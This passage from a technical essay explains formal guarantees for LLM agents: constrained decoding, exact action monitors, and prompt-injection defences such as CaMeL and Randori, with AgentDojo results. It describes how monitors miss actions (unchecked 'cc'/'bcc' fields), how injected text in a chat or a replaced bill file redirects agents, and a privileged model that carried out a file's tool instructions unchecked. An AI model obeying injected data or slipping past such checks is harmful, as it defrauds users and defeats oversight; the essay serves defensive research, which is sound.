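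Dates work the same way but take more steps. If each digit is a token, then after "2026-02-" the next digit can only be 0, 1 or 2. After a 2, the last digit cannot be 9, because 2026 is not a leap year. No prompt can make the system output 30 February, but a prompt can still make it output the wrong day for an operation.

The rescaling has a side effect. Let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that remain at step t. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that a permitted answer y of n tokens then has the probability

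$$\frac{M(y \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{n} Z_t}.$$

No Z_t is larger than 1, so masking never makes a permitted answer less likely. They conclude that masking cannot lower accuracy if the correct answer is permitted and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. But the formula also applies to permitted wrong answers, and in the shop example every label became ten times as likely. If L still contains some forbidden strings, masking can make those more likely too, so a bound measured without the mask no longer applies.

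Masking can also change which label is the most likely. Suppose "refund" consists of the tokens "ref" and "und". The model gives "ref" a probability of 0.5, because "reference" starts the same way, but gives "und" only 0.01 after it. It gives "other" 0.1 and "repair" almost nothing. Without the mask, "other" is therefore 20 times as likely as "refund". With the mask, the first choice depends only on the probabilities of the permitted first tokens, so the model picks "ref" 83% of the time and can then continue only with "und". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling from the correct distribution over permitted outputs is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

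How much the guarantee excludes depends on L. A label can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A user would need about 3,200 labels to spell out a 300-token answer in code at 17 bits per token, and the model would have to output the right label every time. A JSON format with one free-text field excludes almost nothing, because that field can hold any instructions.

### Speed, accuracy and faulty software

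The proof assumes that the software computes the valid tokens correctly. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) checked four open-source programs against the official test suite for JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON formats. XGrammar allowed invalid output in 38 of the suite's 45 test categories, and the other three programs did so in one, seven and eight. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of a set of complicated real-world formats, but all its outputs for those formats complied with them.

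A simple implementation is slow because it checks every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li and colleagues work out in advance which tokens each situation permits, so each step needs only one lookup. The lookup takes about 2.5 microseconds, whereas the fastest earlier program took 72 on JSON formats and more than a thousand on Java code. The preparation takes up to a minute for a JSON format and up to 1.3 hours for the database language SQL. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON on a current server program slowed two 8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that answers took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with small models, so the slowdown depends heavily on the software.

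Most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues found that asking six open-weight models for a format lowered their accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost nothing on average when only asked for a format, and scored slightly higher with enforced JSON than with free text, though one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost up to 59 points when other formats were enforced. Restricting the content of answers can help. Nguyen and colleagues measured gains of up to 17.4% from rules that excluded invalid answers, such as text where the task requires a number.

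The model recovers most of the lost accuracy if it reasons in free text before writing the formatted answer. The grammar doesn't constrain that free text, so an operator who needs the guarantee must keep the reasoning inside the system.

### Monitors that stop actions

A model working as an agent sends emails, edits files or runs programs. Its operator may care more about these actions than about the text that requests them. A monitor checks each action just before it happens. Amer and colleagues give an exact condition under which such a monitor can work without error.

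Let A be a finite set of possible actions, and let Bad be the set of action sequences that break the rule. Every continuation of a sequence in Bad is also in Bad, because later actions cannot undo a violation. When a program has performed the sequence s and is about to perform an action a in A, the monitor either allows a or stops the program. The monitor is exact if it stops the program if and only if s followed by a is in Bad. By their Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable.

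As with guards, an algorithm that decides Bad can serve as the monitor. Conversely, the set of sequences that a monitor allows from start to finish is decidable, since one can run the monitor on each initial part of a sequence in turn. If the monitor is exact, this set contains all the permitted sequences and no others, so Bad is decidable too. If Bad is undecidable, every monitor that stops all violations also stops infinitely many permitted sequences.

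The condition resembles the one for guards but is much easier to meet. If the rule forbids deleting files, a guard would have to predict from a program's text whether it will ever delete one, which is undecidable. A monitor only has to recognise a deletion when the program attempts one, which it can do with a list of forbidden actions. If the program computes forever without attempting a deletion, the monitor never has to intervene.

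Rules can also depend on what has already happened. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It never sends personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never pays any recipient more than a set amount per day.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

The monitor can enforce the last two rules exactly. For the payment limit, it keeps a running daily total for each recipient and blocks any payment that would take the total over the limit, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a large payment into small ones. The monitor can't enforce the first rule exactly, because it needs a judge to decide whether an email contains personal information, and that judge can be wrong.

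A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a duty to do something later. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a program that would have sent the confirmation.

### Actions a monitor can miss

Theorem 2 assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop it. *guardscope* (2026) examines this assumption by tracing 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. For each of eight ways of placing the controls, it determines whether they check, prevent or miss an action.

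The rule itself may also be incomplete. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The gate checked fields such as "recipient" and "to", but the benchmark's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The rule therefore did not cover those emails, although the gate enforced it exactly.

One remedy is to observe effects instead of commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and records its requests to the operating system. This reveals effects that are not visible in the command, such as a network connection opened by a script. It expresses its rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so an operator can prove that a set of rules has a property such as "no network access after reading a sensitive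 file".

Monitoring can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks that raised the share of completed tasks by blocking actions that would have corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish.

### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is called prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), proposed a system called CaMeL that limits what such text can do. It has three parts:

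1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a name or an address. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against the operator's policies before each use of a tool.

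*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel may be able to change the address the model returns, but cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the system read any messages. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the note even when there is no attack and the address is correct, which is one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks.

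CaMeL comes without a proof that its labels are always right, and Garby, Gordon and Sands show in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that they can be wrong. CaMeL updates labels only for the steps that a program performs, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. They also found that the isolation can fail. When the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever tool instructions the file contained, which let an attack through without policy checks.

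Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67% on AgentDojo. The results of Nikolaou and colleagues, who used Claude Haiku 4.5, imply 49 of 97 tasks (51%). An adapted version tested in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed only 29 (30%), but none of 629 attacks succeeded. Some failures are unrelated to security. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 tasks failed with both CaMeL and their extension of it because the program did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix.

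### A proved successor

Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels along, and proved in Lean that the labels enforce a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public results, apart from what an observer might learn from runs that never finish. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proofs directly cover the software that calls the model.

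Strict labels would block many legitimate tasks, so the language has a command, called endorsement, for treating an untrusted value as trusted. The privileged model may use this command only when writing the program, before outside data can influence it. Garby and colleagues prove that these exceptions do not weaken the protection of secrets. They compared their agent, Randori, with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

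| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

The policies halve the number of tasks that CaMeL completes but stop only a few more attacks. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the task's program never uses, so separating the two models is usually enough to defeat it. The policies matter for the remaining third.

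Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker has replaced the bill, and the agent pays it as asked. The labels record that the payment details came from the file, as they would for a genuine bill. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail. Garby and colleagues point out that Debenedetti and colleagues placed such attacks outside CaMeL's threat model.

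CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so its guarantee covers instructions hidden in data but not harmful requests from the user, unless a policy forbids the resulting action. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary can pass an attacker's text on to a person who then acts on it. Secrets can also leak through timing or error messages.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT*, checks the program before it runs, so it can enforce duties that a monitor cannot, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. This is possible because the programs use a restricted language and the check is allowed to reject some safe programs. For example, it sometimes rejects one because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents and finds that most of the loss in completed tasks already occurs with a single agent.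 *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. It uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and manipulated images still get past its checks. *Kairos* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on open-ended tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

### How much of the risk fits into such rules

All these guarantees are exact because their rules concern the form of a text, the type of an action or the source of a value, which a program can check. It can compare a label with a list, add up payments or look up where an address came from. A rule about whether the label is correct, the email reveals something private or the bill is genuine needs a judge, because the answer depends on meaning. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the judge is.

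Exact rules can cover much of the risk from an agent, because it can lose money, delete files or contact strangers only through actions. The rules can limit the damage even if an attacker completely controls the model. If the agent can pay only ten approved recipients, and at most $1,000 a day to each, it can lose at most $10,000 a day, whatever the prompt. The per-recipient limit alone would not cap the total, because an attacker could add recipients. An operator therefore has to work out the worst outcome that the rules together still permit.

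Guarantees by construction cover much less of the risk for a general assistant that answers questions. Its only action is to deliver text, and Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor is exact if the violation is delivering a string from an undecidable set. A monitor of such text therefore has the same limits as a guard. A grammar doesn't help either, because dangerous instructions are ordinary prose, and a grammar that allows ordinary prose also allows them. Only a list of approved answers would exclude them with certainty, but an assistant limited to that list would no longer be general.

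If an assistant writes a harmful program and someone runs it on a monitored computer, the monitor can still stop the harmful action. But there is no monitor to stop a person who reads harmful instructions the assistant wrote and carries them out at home.
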